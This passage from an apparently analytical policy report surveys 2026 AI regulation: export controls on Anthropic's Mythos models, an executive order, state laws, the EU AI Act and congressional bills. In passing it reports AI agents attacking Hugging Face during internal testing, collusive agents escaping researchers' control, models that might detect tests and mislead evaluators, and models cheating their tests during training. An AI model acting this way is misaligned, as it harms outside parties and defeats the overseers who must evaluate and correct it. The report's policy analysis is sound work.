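The government feared that foreign spies would use the models to hack. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them. Lutnick's letter mentioned military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

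Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department regularly sends these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. This one relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

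The department was stretching these powers. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but within weeks the order was no longer in effect.

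Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, he let approved organisations, including some that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. Four days later, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic had by then added more safeguards.

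People still disagree about the motive. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others suspected political punishment, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened anyone in government. The government kept the order secret, which made these suspicions hard to dispel. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

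For 18 days, the order worked somewhat like level four on the scale of strictness, because the state decided who could have a key technology. But it covered only two models, came after their release, and involved no inspectors. The government also controlled Mythos under the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips, rather than under the State Department's separate, stricter system for exporting weapons such as missiles.

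### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software flaws, and it called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The signed version allows the government up to 30 days of access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

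Hacking was again the danger that prompted the executive order. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes current models as able to find unknown flaws, write exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help, and the tests of Mythos support this claim. As written, the order is a mild remedy. It amounts to a voluntary version of level two and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

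On June 26 OpenAI announced that it would at first give its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limit. OpenAI called it a short-term step and said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Several analysts concluded that the voluntary system was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), as did the legal publication Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October. Their argument doesn't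 depend on a formal licensing law, because a company that has watched a rival lose its two best products overnight has a strong reason to agree when an official asks it to delay a release.

The contrary view is based first on the text of the order. An earlier Just Security article argued that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block one. Mayer Brown considers a narrow reading possible, in which the department was responding to two models with unusual hacking abilities and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. OpenAI also agreed to its delay, and the government gave back what it had taken from Anthropic.

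The critics better describe how the system works in practice. The prediction about the courts was reasonable, but the government got its way before a court could stop it. However, "licensing" is too generous a word. A company that wants to build a reactor can read what it must prove and appeal if the regulator refuses. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Developers therefore have to guess what will satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether officials are checking for the right dangers.

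Strict but unpredictable control causes problems that a published rule would not. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions, which makes it hard for companies to plan. RANE warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. The concern about Chinese competitors grew stronger in late July, when anyone could download Kimi K3 while the American system still depended on asking American companies to wait.

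In September, Trump added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which technology companies pledged strong internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord has no effective enforcement. That criticism is fair, but the accord isn't completely empty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors' reports are published, they will show whether the accord has changed much.

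### State laws and the European Union

The laws that legislatures have actually passed are much milder than the June order.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Start | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | 1 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | 1 |
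| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 | 1, then 2 |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 |

The American laws require a company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but they don't say how safe a model must be, so a company could comply with a weak framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state requires. The audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they won't necessarily make the framework a good one. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical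 harm, but the final law left out that ban.

These states wrote their laws with catastrophe in mind. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve help with a weapon, a crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. So legislators accepted that current techniques might produce something this dangerous, and still chose disclosure. That choice makes sense if they thought the probability was low or unknown, because disclosure produces information and places little burden on developers, but it makes much less sense to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years.

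The fines are also small for such companies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a stronger power than any of the three states has. It can add models below the law's compute threshold if it judges them just as capable. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the law is at level two.

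European law imposes duties on developers of open-weight models that carry systemic risk. An order to withdraw such a model would stop the developer from distributing it in Europe but would not erase copies people already had.

China has used something closer to level three since 2023. A company usually has to pass a security assessment and register its generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment mostly covers illegal and politically sensitive content. This is a precedent for licensing AI services, though not on the grounds that they might help someone build a weapon. The system has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of powerful models.

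So far, the only laws that reach level five for a kind of AI model, such as Britain's section 72, target tools for making sexual abuse images. No law makes it a crime to possess a general-purpose model.

### The decision to leave open weights alone

American policy on open weights still follows the NTIA's 2024 recommendation to monitor the risks and act if they grow, instead of restricting publication. This is milder than level one because it gave developers no new disclosure duties. The recommendation was based on a judgement about the models available at the time.

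In 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. Their plan covered only models "still yet to be developed" and named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office. Models that pose at least the cyber threat now exist. The plan has not become law, and the NTIA's promise to act when the evidence changed has not led to any restriction on open weights.

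The present administration has encouraged open models to compete with China. Oddly, it has intervened against two closed models, whose developer could still monitor users and fix weaknesses, but has no rule for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### Proposals for testing and approval

Congress has many proposals in front of it and has passed none of them.

| Proposal | Main control | Level | Stage in early December 2026 |
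|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC Act | Government laboratories test models for nuclear risks | 2 | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside experts assess developers, and the government can block dangerous models | 2, with a power to block | Revised House bill |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | An independent audit before release | Between 2 and 3 | Principles without bill text |
| Hazard-scale framework | Safeguards that depend on a hazard level, with federal examiners inside companies | Between 2 and 3 | Policy paper |
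| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | 3 | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on growth | 3, with parts of 4 | Discussion draft |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and approval for other advanced systems | 3 and 5 | Bill |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which improves the chances of the stricter proposals, though Trump could still veto them.

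The ATOMIC Act, backed by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, would have Energy Department laboratories test large developers' models for nuclear risks before the public can use them. Deseret News' *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill covers models that help someone get a nuclear weapon, models that scheme about nuclear facilities, and models that generate "restricted data", the legal term for nuclear information that is classified from the moment it is created. The bill therefore treats some possible model outputs as nuclear secrets, but does not treat the models themselves as nuclear weapons. An aide to Maloy said it would not put guardrails on AI, because "it all starts with research".

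Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent organisations to assess whether the largest developers were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

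Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI in October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write safety standards, and no developer should release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the risks as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from test environments. It also calls for separate standards for open-source models. The plan stops just short of government licensing because an auditor, rather than a regulator, would in effect approve each release.

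Cantwell has left important details open, including the penalties and who would choose and pay the auditor. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that penalties could be civil or criminal, and that lawmakers would settle them while writing a bill. The choice of auditor matters because a company that can pick its own may look for a lenient one.

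In a mixed assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This argument is mainly about who should regulate, rather than how strictly. It is strongest where state laws conflict, but so far the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are fairly similar, and even OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes them as harmonised approaches. A weak federal law that replaced all three could protect the public less than they do.

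Overriding state laws has been one of the main bargaining points in Congress. In September, senators were discussing a duty of care that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

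### A hazard scale copied from nuclear safety

An unsigned policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, borrows most openly from nuclear regulation. It would give government scientists and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks.

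The scale is modelled on two existing systems, of which the nuclear one suits AI much less well. The US Energy Department puts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, based on whether an accident could do serious harm only close to the material, across the site, or beyond its boundary. Engineers can work this out mainly from the amount and type of radioactive material. No comparable quantity exists for an AI model, and training compute is a poor substitute because methods keep improving.

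Biosafety levels are a closer match. Experts rate work with a germ from one to four by how easily the germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. A panel could similarly rate a model by how much it helps a novice with a weapon, how well it attacks a defended network and how often it ignores instructions. The panel's members would disagree more than physicists do about plutonium, and a model that recognised the tests could mislead them. A rough public scale would still be better than letting each company write and change its own thresholds, as Anthropic does now.

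Resident examiners would have been useful in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an examiner with no stake in the training schedule might have taken those signs more seriously. But examiners would need to be able to stop a run, and the paper is unclear about whether they could.

The paper compares AI to nuclear materials and weapons systems, but its proposals would not stop the public from using frontier models. In substance, it proposes regulating AI companies like power plants and applying ordinary weapons-testing rules to the military's own AI. Its section on "weapons-grade accountability" applies only to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to test such systems before use and disclose known risks, and they could be liable for concealing them.

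### Bills with a power to say no

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) based his case partly on "rogue collusive AI agents" that researchers had already lost control of. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement even for some companies, because a statute would have to set out who decides and on what grounds. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

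The SAFE AI Act, from Maloy, Jacobs and Representative Don Beyer, goes further. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. The bill would therefore cover internal tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

The draft also covers the technique, not just individual models. A federal AI centre could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs belong to level four, although the draft has nothing like an international inspection system.

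The bill's worst flaw is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. In 18 months, at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold. Growth that fast makes an emergency power more important than it would be for most products. A House bill from July would have created such a power on its own, letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

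### Limits that developers would agree on

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits over time, but only after showing they had adequate safeguards for the next step. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They are concerned about what current techniques could lead to, and would let companies keep selling today's models.

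OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It comes directly from the pretraining loss:

perplexity = *e*^(loss)

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum. Companies might agree, for example, not to go below 1.8 on a particular body of text until they had shown that their safeguards worked. Unlike a limit on training compute, this one would still apply if better methods let companies reach the same perplexity with fewer chips.

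Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that loss is a good measure of ability. He also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without lowering its perplexity. This objection is serious because OpenAI's models learned to cheat their tests during reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen limit could shift effort into the part of training that has caused the most trouble.

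A broader set of tests could probably fix some of this. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a company that broke the agreement could gain a large lead and would face no legal penalty. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth would solve both problems for companies in the United States, but not for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

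### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill is the only one of these proposals that reaches level five. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

The bill comes closest to the treatment of nuclear weapons, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, compared with a minimum of 25 years for possessing an atomic weapon. But its permanent ban applies to superintelligent systems, which nobody has built. Other advanced models would require approval before deployment, as a medicine or a reactor does. Its sponsors therefore consider the technique dangerous enough to ban if it is used to build superintelligence, but would license the models it has produced so far.

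A court enforcing a ban on superintelligence would need to know which systems the ban covers. Prosecutors can show that an object is a nuclear weapon by examining it, but to convict someone of building superintelligence, they would have to prove that a system greatly exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. By then, the ban might have come too late. A workable ban would have to forbid something measurable that comes earlier, such as a training run above a certain size or fully automated AI research.
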